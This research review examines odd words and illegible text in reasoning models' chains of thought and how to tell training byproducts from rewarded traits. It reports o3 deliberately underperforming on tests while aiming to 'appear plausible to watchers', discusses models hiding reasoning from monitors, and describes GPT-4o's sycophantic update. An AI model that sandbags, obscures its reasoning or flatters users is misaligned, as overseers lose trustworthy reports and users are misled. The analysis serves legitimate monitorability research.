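The researchers compared how often each word occurs in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) quotes their figures for "marinade" in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. The word was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as in ordinary text, and 6,943 times as common in its reasoning on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers want when it has a reason not to. The ratio for "overshadow" reached about 60,000. These ratios are huge partly because the words are so rare in ordinary text. If ordinary text contained "marinade" once in two million words, a ratio of 8,344 would mean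 that o3 used it once in about 240 words, or roughly once a page.

Some of o3's odd words do have a meaning. While planning to do badly on a test on purpose, it wrote "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" means people who might check its work. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the paper, sees a spectrum from terms like this to fifty repetitions of "marinade illusions", with many hard-to-classify cases in between.

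### Six explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can operate together. The first is that the model is developing a better language. Ordinary words would gradually take on specialised meanings that let the model think in fewer tokens, and "watchers" could be an early example. 1a3orn expects such a language to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. Under this law, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/(r+b)^a$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

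The second explanation is that the words are spandrels, which here means repeated words that serve no purpose. Reinforcement learning would have strengthened chance repetitions that accompanied right answers, as with the stutter in the eight rollouts. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who won in red socks and now wears them to every important game. The best argument for this explanation is that it is hard to imagine what thought could consist of writing "illusions" ten times.

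The third explanation, context refresh, is that useless words might help a model escape from a rut. In one transcript, o3 keeps returning to the question of whether testers could tell that it had failed deliberately. It repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then reaches a clear conclusion. The filler may have pushed the earlier reasoning far enough back in the context to weaken its influence. If so, strange words should come in large blocks, and they should be rarer in models that can use tools, because a tool's output also breaks up the text. However, repetition can reinforce itself, which would make it a risky way out of a rut.

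The fourth explanation is that the model deliberately hides its thoughts from people who might read them. o3 does write about watchers, which gives this some support. But a model with something to hide should use strange words more in alignment tests, and "marinade" was about 20% more common on science questions than in those tests. A model that always obscured its thoughts would not use strange words more in alignment tests, but 1a3orn considers that far-fetched. 1a3orn also sees no way for the habit to arise if developers don't train on the content of the reasoning.

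The fifth explanation is natural drift, in which language changes without serving any purpose. The speech of people isolated on an island changes over the centuries without becoming better suited to the island. Similarly, when a program checks only the final answer, the reward does nothing to keep the model's reasoning in standard English. If drift is the whole explanation, developers should be able to penalise strange language without hurting performance.

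The last explanation is a conflict between habits that each make sense alone (1a3orn calls them shards). For example, people find it hard to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because reading the word interferes. A person can hide such confusion, but a model's confusion can only appear in its tokens. If this is right, strange words should be most common on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two subjects, and should not increase much over training.

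Removing the words and seeing whether the model does worse would help distinguish these explanations. 1a3orn predicts the result only for the first three, and the other predictions in the table are inferences from the explanations.

| Explanation | Expected effect of removing the words |
|---|---|
| Better language | Much worse performance |
| Spandrels | Little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Somewhat worse, or fewer problems solved over several attempts |
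| Deliberate obfuscation | Worse if the words carry hidden reasoning, no effect if they only distract the reader |
| Natural drift | Worse if the words are deleted, no effect if ordinary words replace them |
| Conflicting habits | No effect, or better |

1a3orn suggests that a word's role might also change during training. The word might start as a spandrel, a by-product with no function, then persist because it refreshes the context, and eventually become part of useful reasoning. Biologists would call this co-option.

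### Jose's test of 14 models

Outsiders can't edit o3's hidden working, so Arun Jose looked for the same behaviour in models whose working is visible. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then graded the working in pieces of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. These fragments all come from DeepSeek-R1's working on one chemistry question:

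| Score | Fragment |
|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "SO sulfuric Isaac get earlierDeut" |
| 8 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

The six Claude models' reasoning was readable throughout. The other four reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and a large Qwen3 model) all sometimes lapsed into illegible text, then returned to normal for the final answer. R1-Zero had the highest average illegibility score of those Jose reported, at 4.59, followed by R1 at 4.30 and QwQ at 3.78. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the problem to reinforcement learning. The text became less legible towards the end of the reasoning, and it was less legible on harder questions even after he adjusted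 for length.

He then tried the removal test on QwQ, cutting off its reasoning at the first piece that scored 6 or more and making the model answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%. The abstract of Jose's paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy, but both figures could describe the same result. For example, if 40% of answers were right at first, a 53% fall would leave 19% right, and wrong answers would rise from 60% to 81%, an increase of about 35%.

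Jose concluded that QwQ makes some use of the illegible text. But his test removed everything after the cut, including any readable calculation the answer depended on. A commenter pointed this out and suggested deleting only the nonsensical words, then fine-tuning the model on the edited reasoning so that it gets used to reasoning without them. The commenter was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for reasoning as illegible as o3's, because even a capable model has trouble telling which words matter. He repeated his test with pieces of 500 characters and got similar results, but this only places the cut more precisely and still removes everything after it.

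Caleb Biddulph, who had blamed unfamiliarity for the drop in the loan experiment, suggested replacing the nonsensical words with dots in the fine-tuning examples. If the model still did well, it would not have needed the words themselves. Nobody seems to have tried either version on these models.

Jose also had QwQ answer every question 100 times and checked whether it did better when its reasoning was harder to read. It did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation between illegibility and correctness was 0.061, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. A private language that worked better than English should have produced more right answers, so this result counts against the first explanation, at least for QwQ.

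### Gibberish from a badly configured server

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, doubted that its reasoning was normally so strange. Jose had reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that run open models. Some of these companies configure R1 badly, which can make its output look like words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the companies that returned readable reasoning ran a version with rounded weights, which would suggest that the gibberish was R1's real behaviour.

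Nostalgebraist (2026) settled most of this in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* by rerunning Jose's code with a different company hosting the model. Both runs used 100 questions with three answers each, and both companies seem to have rounded the model's weights to 8 bits.

| | Original run (Targon) | New run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
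| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the second run, the gibberish disappeared and the model did better at the task. On the questions where the original reasoning was least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. A faulty server is unlikely to make a model both more readable and more accurate, so the fault was almost certainly in the first run. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either run with an official version.

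Jose found this convincing. He wrote that his paper did not support some of its claims, and that he should have measured the model's performance on each company's servers to check which were serving it properly. He still thought illegible text could help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more, and nostalgebraist agreed that the new run does not rule this out. The removal test also used QwQ, which the new run did not cover. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the server, but he isn't confident.

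*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and limits on what a language model can detect when it judges legibility. In a comment on Jose's post, the same researcher adds that different judges gave inconsistent scores and may have marked down Chinese words that made sense in context. The researcher also gave QwQ complete pieces of its earlier working. QwQ answered better after less readable pieces, but the effect disappeared once the researcher adjusted for length. Longer working tends to contain both more reasoning and more strange text, so a comparison that ignores length can make the strange text look useful.

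### Training models to write gibberish

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about servers by producing strange reasoning in models they train themselves. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two small Qwen models distilled from R1. The researchers used GRPO to train the models on maths problems, rewarding correct answers and adding pressures that might disturb the language.

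| Added pressure | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 1.5 and a bonus for keeping many tokens probable | Correct working, with random fragments between the steps |
| Reward for departing from the starting model | Correct working, followed by hundreds of repeated symbols |
| The same reward at a temperature of 0.3 | Ordinary, readable working |
| A budget of 50 tokens | A few empty sentences and a guess |

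In one answer of the first kind, the model works out how long someone must babysit to buy an $800 phone. It subtracts a $240 trade-in and divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week to get seven weeks. Bits of computer code and words in a dozen scripts interrupt the sentences, but every step is there in English. The model had evidently learned to work around the fragments, which the high temperature kept putting into its rollouts. With a larger set of problems, models trained at a temperature of 1.5 wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 1, so the habit was in the weights.

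The repeated symbols appear after the answer because adding junk there is an easy way to depart from the starting model without spoiling the reasoning that earns the main reward.

Some tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred in separate runs with different random seeds. Something about the starting network or the setup must have made them more likely. A model's repeated use of an odd word is therefore poor evidence that the word serves a purpose, and this could also apply to o3's use of "marinade".

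None of the models learned to reason in a compressed code, even with a tight token budget. Under the 50-token budget, one wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice and "The answer is 14" once. The repetition helped it reach the target length, but the answer was wrong. A commenter who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prediction markets reports that its reasoning looked normal when the reward pushed it to write about 600 tokens, became strange at 1,000, and was complete gibberish at 1,600, possibly because the model had run out of useful things to write. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this report is only anecdotal.

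These are small models under artificial pressures, and the researchers judged from reading the gibberish that it did nothing, without testing what happened when they removed it. Another commenter expects that with longer training a model would start to use its gibberish occasionally, because it is already there.

### Showing o3 its own words

Nostalgebraist tested o3 more directly by putting its own vocabulary in the prompt. In one test, nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it worked out what the phrase meant. The model treated this as a puzzle, counting the letters in each word and looking for synonyms whose initials might spell something. Then it fell into the habit itself and wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, followed by "(lol)". After that it tried shifting the initials of the original words along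 the alphabet. It then produced several similar loops, without ever noting that its own writing resembled the phrase it was analysing.

Nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that the repeated phrases are not a code that the model understands. Schoen objects that o3 treats a user's message and its own reasoning as separate channels, so its confusion about a word in one is weak evidence of how it uses that word in the other. Nostalgebraist answers that in this test the analysis and the loops appeared side by side in o3's reasoning, and o3 still missed the connection.

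The test is weaker than it looks, because a network can use a token without being able to describe how, just as people use grammar they can't explain. The loop itself is better evidence, because if fourteen copies of a phrase perform some computation, they do it very inefficiently.

### Mixed languages and shorthand

Reasoning models also switch languages in the middle of their working. DeepSeek noticed this while training R1 and added a reward for consistency:

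$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the working}}$$

DeepSeek's reward for consistent language would give a score of 0.95 to 1,000 words of reasoning that were all English except for 50 Chinese words. DeepSeek's report, which Jose quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's typology, says that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

1a3orn treats this drop in performance as evidence against pure drift, which predicts no drop. But it is weak evidence that the model had found a better language, because a second reward can interfere with the first during training even if the behaviour it suppresses is useless. Pretraining could also explain some of the drop. If a model learned certain kinds of reasoning mainly from Chinese text, or from people's rough notes, it may do slightly better when it writes in that language or style.

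In 2026, 1a3orn looked more closely at the reasoning of a later model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a language reward and a length penalty. The model dropped verbs and spaces as its reasoning went on, and in puzzles about animals it shortened their names. This shorthand did not always save tokens, despite the length penalty. For example, the abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

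Another clue is that the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*, and someone who types Chinese by sound can easily choose the wrong one, so the model presumably learned the mistake from human writing. 1a3orn concludes that this shorthand imitates human notes. That seems right for the V3.2 examples, but it can't explain "marinade", which nobody uses in notes about chemistry.

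Language mixing has since increased in at least one OpenAI model. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, as one would expect from drift or bilingual training text. They were also more frequent when the model's reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, which suggests that at least some of them are symptoms of a failure.

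### Which stage of training was responsible

Most of these explanations assume that o3's strange language came from training it to get right answers. In March 2026, OpenAI published Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which compares copies of the model saved at successive points in that training, all before its safety training.

Early copies of the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later copies used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model, even when the task didn't mention monitoring or scoring. The researchers had to read a lot of the reasoning by hand to notice this, because each word looks unremarkable alone. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI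 safety or testing. In five alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared in its reasoning more often than "OpenAI".

The excerpts show that some of the stranger vocabulary was already present too. A copy of the model from late in this stage wrote that monitors "can inspect vantage of conversation", and others used "parted" and "illusions" just as oddly. The excerpts mostly lack the heavy repetition. In comments on the work, Schoen says that runs like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before safety training and seem to be a direct result of it. Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the chain of thought, to teach the model to reason about OpenAI's safety rules.

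Schoen had previously blamed the training for right answers and was surprised by the difference, which makes the claim more credible. But OpenAI has published only a few transcripts from before the safety training, and no count of repeated words before and after it. It is also unclear why imitating examples of careful reasoning would make a model repeat words. If Schoen is right, the reinforcement of odd words that happened to appear in successful rollouts may explain how o3 acquired some of them, but not why the final model repeated them so heavily.

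Schoen concludes more broadly from the earlier copies that rewarding correct answers will, by default, shift the meanings of words until people can no longer reliably follow the models' reasoning. Schoen compares the result to personal notes in a shorthand that has evolved over the years and that nobody else can read, so it need not be a new language.

Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn doubt that reinforcement learning makes models' reasoning hard to read by default. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and found nothing as strange as o3's, even before its safety training. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably received more reinforcement learning. On this view, readability depends on details of the training setup, especially how the model wrote when reinforcement learning began. 1a3orn adds that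 using "watchers" to mean graders is new jargon, and that children can invent stranger languages in minutes.

Schoen replies that other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, directly or by accident. Nostalgebraist had pointed out that recent Claude models' reasoning stayed readable even though Anthropic said it had stopped directly rewarding or penalising it. It later emerged that the program scoring some of the models' answers had mistakenly been given access to their reasoning, so Claude is a poor test of what happens when training puts no pressure on reasoning.

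Nostalgebraist objects that this argument could explain any result. If a model with strange reasoning supports Schoen's view, and one with readable reasoning must have been under hidden pressure, no model could count against it. The one case with public information about the pressure is also evidence against Schoen's view, since OpenAI's fine-tuning of o3's reasoning apparently made it less readable. Schoen thinks this confuses different kinds of pressure, because fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about safety rules is not the same as rewarding a model for pleasant, readable English.

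R1-Zero comes closest to a fair test because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Schoen notes that DeepSeek found repetition and mixed languages in R1-Zero's reasoning, and added further training to make R1 more readable. Nostalgebraist doesn't deny this but remembers R1-Zero as much more legible than o3. Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 are close, at 4.59 and 4.30, but R1's score came from the faulty server, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the extra training helped.

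They also disagree about how many separate cases there are. Schoen points to similar oddities in several OpenAI models, including the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its later models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, they would have inherited its habits and should not count as new evidence. Nostalgebraist sees the oddities as typical of OpenAI, whose models also overuse certain phrases in their final answers.

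Schoen is almost certain that repeated identical sequences do nothing, and nostalgebraist agrees. Schoen is just as sure that some other uses of the same strange words do something, and nostalgebraist allows that some of these may be useful, if opaque. They still disagree about how most models would write if nobody intervened. That is hard for outsiders to check, because developers seldom disclose whether any part of training acted on the chain of thought.

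## How to tell a byproduct from a designed or rewarded trait

Developers can check more than outsiders can, for example by scoring edited answers, comparing saved copies of a model or retraining it with one thing changed. Researchers have used all of these tests on other habits, and any of them can give misleading results.

### What the developer asked for

The easiest test is to look for the trait in the developer's documents, such as the published specification for the model's behavior, the system prompt and the instructions to raters. If the trait is there, someone intended it. In the prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, OpenAI asked for "playful use of language". The published parts of that prompt do not mention goblins, so OpenAI seems to have intended the playfulness but not the goblins.

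The absence of a trait from these documents is weaker evidence, because companies don't publish everything they write. Sometimes the developer intended only a narrower version of the trait. For example, Tülu 3's fine-tuning data includes 220 prompts that teach the model that Ai2 made it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

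Documents also show only what the developer wanted, which may differ from what training rewarded. OpenAI's specification discouraged flattery, but in 2025 the company released a model that flattered its users.

### What selection predicts

Suppose a model includes a habit in a fraction $f$ of its answers. Let $r_1$ be the average reward of answers with the habit and $r_0$ the average reward of answers without it. A small step of reinforcement learning then changes the model's score for the habit in proportion to

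$$f(1-f)(r_1 - r_0)$$

The habit grows if answers with it earn more reward on average, for whatever reason. Selection is slow while the habit is rare. If the gap in reward is 0.1, the expression equals 0.025 when half the answers have the habit and only 0.001 when one in a hundred does, so chance matters more at the start.

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model applies similar reasoning to a model's motives. It treats a network as a collection of patterns of computation and predicts that a pattern will gain influence if the behaviour it causes gets selected. When several patterns cause the same rewarded behaviour, which one the network ends up with also depends on how easy each is to learn and on chance. Applied to verbal habits, this reasoning predicts that training will tend to remove a habit that lowers reward, provided the model sometimes leaves it out, but it predicts very little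 about a habit that has no effect on reward.

The gap between $r_1$ and $r_0$ can come from the trait itself or from whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose that answers with a certain phrase are right 60% of the time and answers without it 50% of the time. If preventing the model from writing the phrase lowers the 60% to 59%, the phrase itself contributes one point and the things that accompany it contribute the other nine. In Sober's terms, all ten points contribute to selection *of* the phrase, but only one contributes to selection *for* it.

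### Comparing rewards for paired answers

A developer can measure how a trait itself affects the reward by taking two answers that differ only in that trait and scoring both with the reward used in training. If the answer with the trait consistently scores higher, training rewarded the trait. Such pairs are hard to make, but Peng and colleagues came close by reversing the order of "not X, but Y", which kept the content of the sentence the same.

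OpenAI's goblin audit compared different answers to the same task and found that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21 (16 out of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 of them about 1.3% of the time. A developer who tested 20 such rewards would have a 23% chance of finding at least one result this strong. Coincidence is unlikely in the goblin case, because goblins were already known to be concentrated in Nerdy answers. But anyone who finds a suspicious reward by searching should check it on new answers.

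Paired scoring works poorly for habits that are hard to isolate. The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that anyone can search for a noun, but a reward might also change how often a model uses tools or how it frames an ambiguous question, which is harder to search for.

The test also fails on a model's reasoning if the reward depends only on the final answer. Deleting every "marinade" from a finished o3 transcript would leave its reward unchanged, whether or not the word had helped o3 find the answer. To learn whether it helped, a researcher has to remove the word before the model answers.

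### Removing the trait

If a model does just as well without its odd words, it probably doesn't need them. But small tests can miss a real effect. On 100 questions with a success rate of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably detect a loss of two or three points.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret. The model normally writes those words, so removing them creates a context that was rare or absent in training, and that alone may hurt performance. Cutting off QwQ's illegible reasoning had this problem, and it also removed any readable steps after the cut.

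An unfamiliar context can change a model's behaviour considerably. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 often replied that he did not invent it. Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before such questions, and the false denials became less common whatever the examples contained. Even examples of the assistant denying that someone had invented something reduced the denials, though one would expect them to encourage more. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the habit for short questions with nothing before them.

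One remedy, also suggested for Jose's test, is to train the model further on reasoning without the odd words. Suppose the model gets 80% of questions right normally, 65% when someone deletes the words, and 79% after this further training. Most of the drop then probably came from the model being unused to reasoning without the words, though it might instead have learned a new way to do what they used to do. The result would show that a model can manage without the words, but not that the original model made no use of them.

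A drop that survives this control shows only that the words are useful now. They may have started as an accident and become useful later. A researcher could check by repeating the removal test on copies of the model from different points in training. If removing the words does harm only in the later copies, they probably started as an accident.

Without such tests, people tend to rely on plausible stories. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists would accept an explanation because it was plausible and, if it failed, replace it with another of the same kind. It is just as easy to invent a use for fourteen copies of a phrase. Calling the copies a spandrel can also be just a story if the only evidence is that nobody can think of a use for them. Either explanation has to predict something that its rivals don't. For example, the idea that filler refreshes the context predicts less filler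 in models that use tools.

### Following a trait through training

Comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training shows when a trait appeared, which narrows down the cause. If the trait first appears during supervised fine-tuning, the final round of reinforcement learning can't have created it.

Murray and colleagues tracked several of Tülu 3's habits in this way. One was giving unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, which they measured by translating simple English questions into Malay and comparing how often the answers were short. The habits had come from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning generally didn't remove them, but strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which.

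A habit can survive reinforcement learning without being useful. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, the questions often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and about 65% of the answers used sympy, a Python tool for algebra that Tülu 3 can't run. The model learned to associate LaTeX with sympy. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because it often made up incorrect output for the tool. This habit survived a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers.

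When a trait appears can also be misleading, because developers change many things in each stage of training. A trait that grows during reinforcement learning may have earned reward, occurred alongside something that did, or become more common by chance.

### Retraining without the suspected cause

The most direct way to test what causes a habit is to change one thing and train again. Tülu 3 often ends maths solutions with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 of its fine-tuning examples contain this pattern, and the phrase occurs in 93% of those where the problem has two numbered parts. Murray and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same kind of problems with the phrase deleted, and these models never used it. Models trained on a mix of examples with and without the phrase used it some of the time, depending on the proportions.

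This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning examples caused the habit. But the phrase is not a byproduct, because it was in the text the model was trained to imitate. Writing it lowered the loss, although nobody at Ai2 seems to have wanted it.

The denials about Franklin, by contrast, are a byproduct. About 250 fine-tuning examples reject a false claim, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, and none denies a true one. The model learned to deny claims phrased this way, including true ones. Removing these examples or adding correct answers about real inventions made the false denials less common, while the models still rejected over 90% of false claims.

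Retraining can mislead when a habit has several causes. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole set reduced false denials more than leaving out the 250 alone. If either of two causes is enough to produce a habit, removing only one might change nothing, and a researcher who tested each separately could wrongly dismiss both. These experiments also left out most of the later reinforcement learning, so they don't show how a full training run would have turned out.

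### Blocking part of the training signal

A researcher can also keep the data unchanged and block part of what the network learns from it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) did this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* to study why networks compute things that don't help predict the next token. Earlier work mostly explained such features by their role in the finished network, while Rofin and colleagues looked at which part of training had produced them.

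A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represents the whole board internally, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Training could produce this in two ways. Information about these squares may help the model predict later moves, when attention can retrieve it. Or the information may be useful at other points in the game, and the model may compute it everywhere because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

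Rofin and colleagues retrained the model on the same data in the same order and split every update into three parts. They added up how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean the part helped.

| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
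| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves through attention | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't affect the next move, the direct signal is indistinguishable from zero, while the signals from later predictions and from shared weights are positive. A feature that helps with later predictions is not a byproduct, because it lowers the loss on those predictions. A feature that is present only because the weights are shared is much more like a spandrel. So before calling a word useless, one should check whether the model uses it hundreds of tokens later.

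Blocking a signal can also do general damage. In one artificial task, the network had to identify which tokens followed an "A" and use this information later. When researchers blocked the signal from later predictions, the network represented this information less well and failed to learn the task at all. If a habit vanished from a network this impaired, its absence would be weak evidence about where the habit came from.

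### Comparing independently trained models

A trait that appears in only one of many training runs is probably an accident of that run. If it appears in all of them, it must have a cause that the runs share, but that doesn't mean the trait is useful.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares three kinds of network, two of which are not transformers. The researchers trained each kind six times on the same web text from different random starting points, saving 73 copies of each model during training. In every model, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words too closely, then those of longer and longer sequences. Nobody designed these phases, and they are presumably a consequence of learning to predict text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a structure for counting spacing tokens that also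 formed from different random starting points, and suggests that the architecture and the data dictate such structures.

The main danger is counting related models as independent cases. The three sizes of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all show the habits that Murray and colleagues measured. But they learned from the same fine-tuning examples, so together they are closer to one case than to three. 1a3orn raises the same kind of doubt about counting OpenAI's later models separately from o3.

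### Proving that a trait had to appear

The strongest evidence that a trait is a byproduct is a proof that it must follow from something else that was selected. François and colleagues proved this for immune cells, in which poor-quality molecules must suppress the response to good ones. They call such a trait a phenotypic spandrel.

Their simplest circuit shows why. The cell makes receptors at a constant rate, each receptor binds to a molecule, and the bound pair lasts for a time that depends on the molecule's quality, $\mu$. With $L_n$ molecules of quality $\mu_n$, the number of bound pairs settles at

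$$T = \frac{\sum_n \mu_n L_n}{\sum_n L_n}$$

which is the average quality. Suppose the cell responds when $T$ is at least 4. A hundred molecules of quality 4 give a $T$ of 4, and so would ten or a million, so the cell ignores quantity as it should. But if a hundred molecules of quality 3 join the first hundred, $T$ falls to 3.5 and the cell stops responding.

The proof covers many other circuits, but not cells with a great many amplification steps, because poor molecules then contribute almost nothing. One published model with 25 steps shows no such suppression. The proof also doesn't determine which molecules suppress the response most. The worst molecules do in the simple circuit, but in real immune cells it is those just below the threshold. The worst ones hardly suppress it at all, which is fortunate because they include the body's own molecules, by far the most common. Selection may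 therefore have shaped the suppression even if it didn't create it. François and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a natural trait is a spandrel without detailed historical data and comparisons.

Greedy decoding must eventually loop if a model predicts each token from only the last two. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so a loop is guaranteed only after 2.5 billion steps. That guarantee cannot explain a loop that begins after 200 steps.

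Pipis and colleagues' calculation about the student that keeps going back is more useful. In that calculation, the student's looping under greedy decoding follows from the loss, just as suppression follows from ignoring quantity. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a released model is in this position at the start of a particular loop.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Some unwanted traits are not byproducts. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

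OpenAI clearly didn't intend its GPT‑4o update to make the model sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable, since its specification discourages this. But it did intend something close to it. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective, and it relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

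An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.2 and raises its user-feedback reward by 0.3. If the main reward has weight $w$ and user feedback has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total reward by $0.3(1-w) - 0.2w$.

| Weight of the main reward | Effect of flattery on the total reward |
|---|---|
| 0.70, before the update | −0.05 |
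| 0.62, after one change | −0.01 |
| 0.54, after two changes | +0.03 |

After either change alone, training would still discourage flattery. After both, it would reward it.

OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Trials of this kind rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training, so they can't be expected to reveal a bias in those ratings.

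Flattery was therefore probably a rewarded trait that nobody intended. Users can give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so rewarding thumbs-ups would select *for* agreement. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has published no comparison of ratings for flattering and plain versions of the same answer. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so the rollback doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

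### Four habits classified

The table applies these tests to four of the habits. None of the four was intended, so the classification depends on whether training rewarded them.

| Habit | Did training reward the habit itself? | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably, through user feedback | Unintended but rewarded | Fairly high, though it rests on OpenAI's own account |
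| ChatGPT's goblins | With the Nerdy prompt, the reward favoured either the words or the playful style around them. Without it, not until goblins entered the fine-tuning data | Mixed, and different at different stages | High that the reward contributed, low on whether the words themselves earned it |
| Loops under greedy decoding | Training rewarded copying, but apparently not endless repetition, except where the data contained loops | Byproduct | High for small models, moderate for reasoning models |
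| o3's repeated words | Unknown | Probably a byproduct | Low, especially for words that sometimes carry meaning |

OpenAI could raise the confidence in the last row by further training two copies of o3, one from before safety training and one from after, on reasoning without the repeated words, and checking whether either does worse.

### Whether developers can avoid such habits

In *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, the essayist David Oks (2026) thinks habits like these are inevitable. He starts from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how people learn from each other. Farmers in ancient Mesoamerica found that soaking maize in water and ash prevented pellagra, a deadly disease. They also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. Since nobody could tell which step mattered, it was safest to copy them all.

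Oks argues that language models face the same problem in training after pretraining. A long answer receives a single score that doesn't show which features earned it, so the rational response is to reproduce them all. He sees much merit in the rival view that such quirks are technical bugs caused by imperfect training, but he finds his own view more promising.

His argument fits reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. He groups the two together as training that scores whole outputs, but supervised fine-tuning scores every token. Some of his own examples probably come from supervised fine-tuning, such as the word "elucidate" making certain models write code. Murray and colleagues traced this habit in Tülu 3 to the fine-tuning data, where "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times and 85% of those uses are in one set of coding examples. The feedback was as fine-grained as in pretraining,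 and the habit arose because formal language and code kept occurring together in the data.

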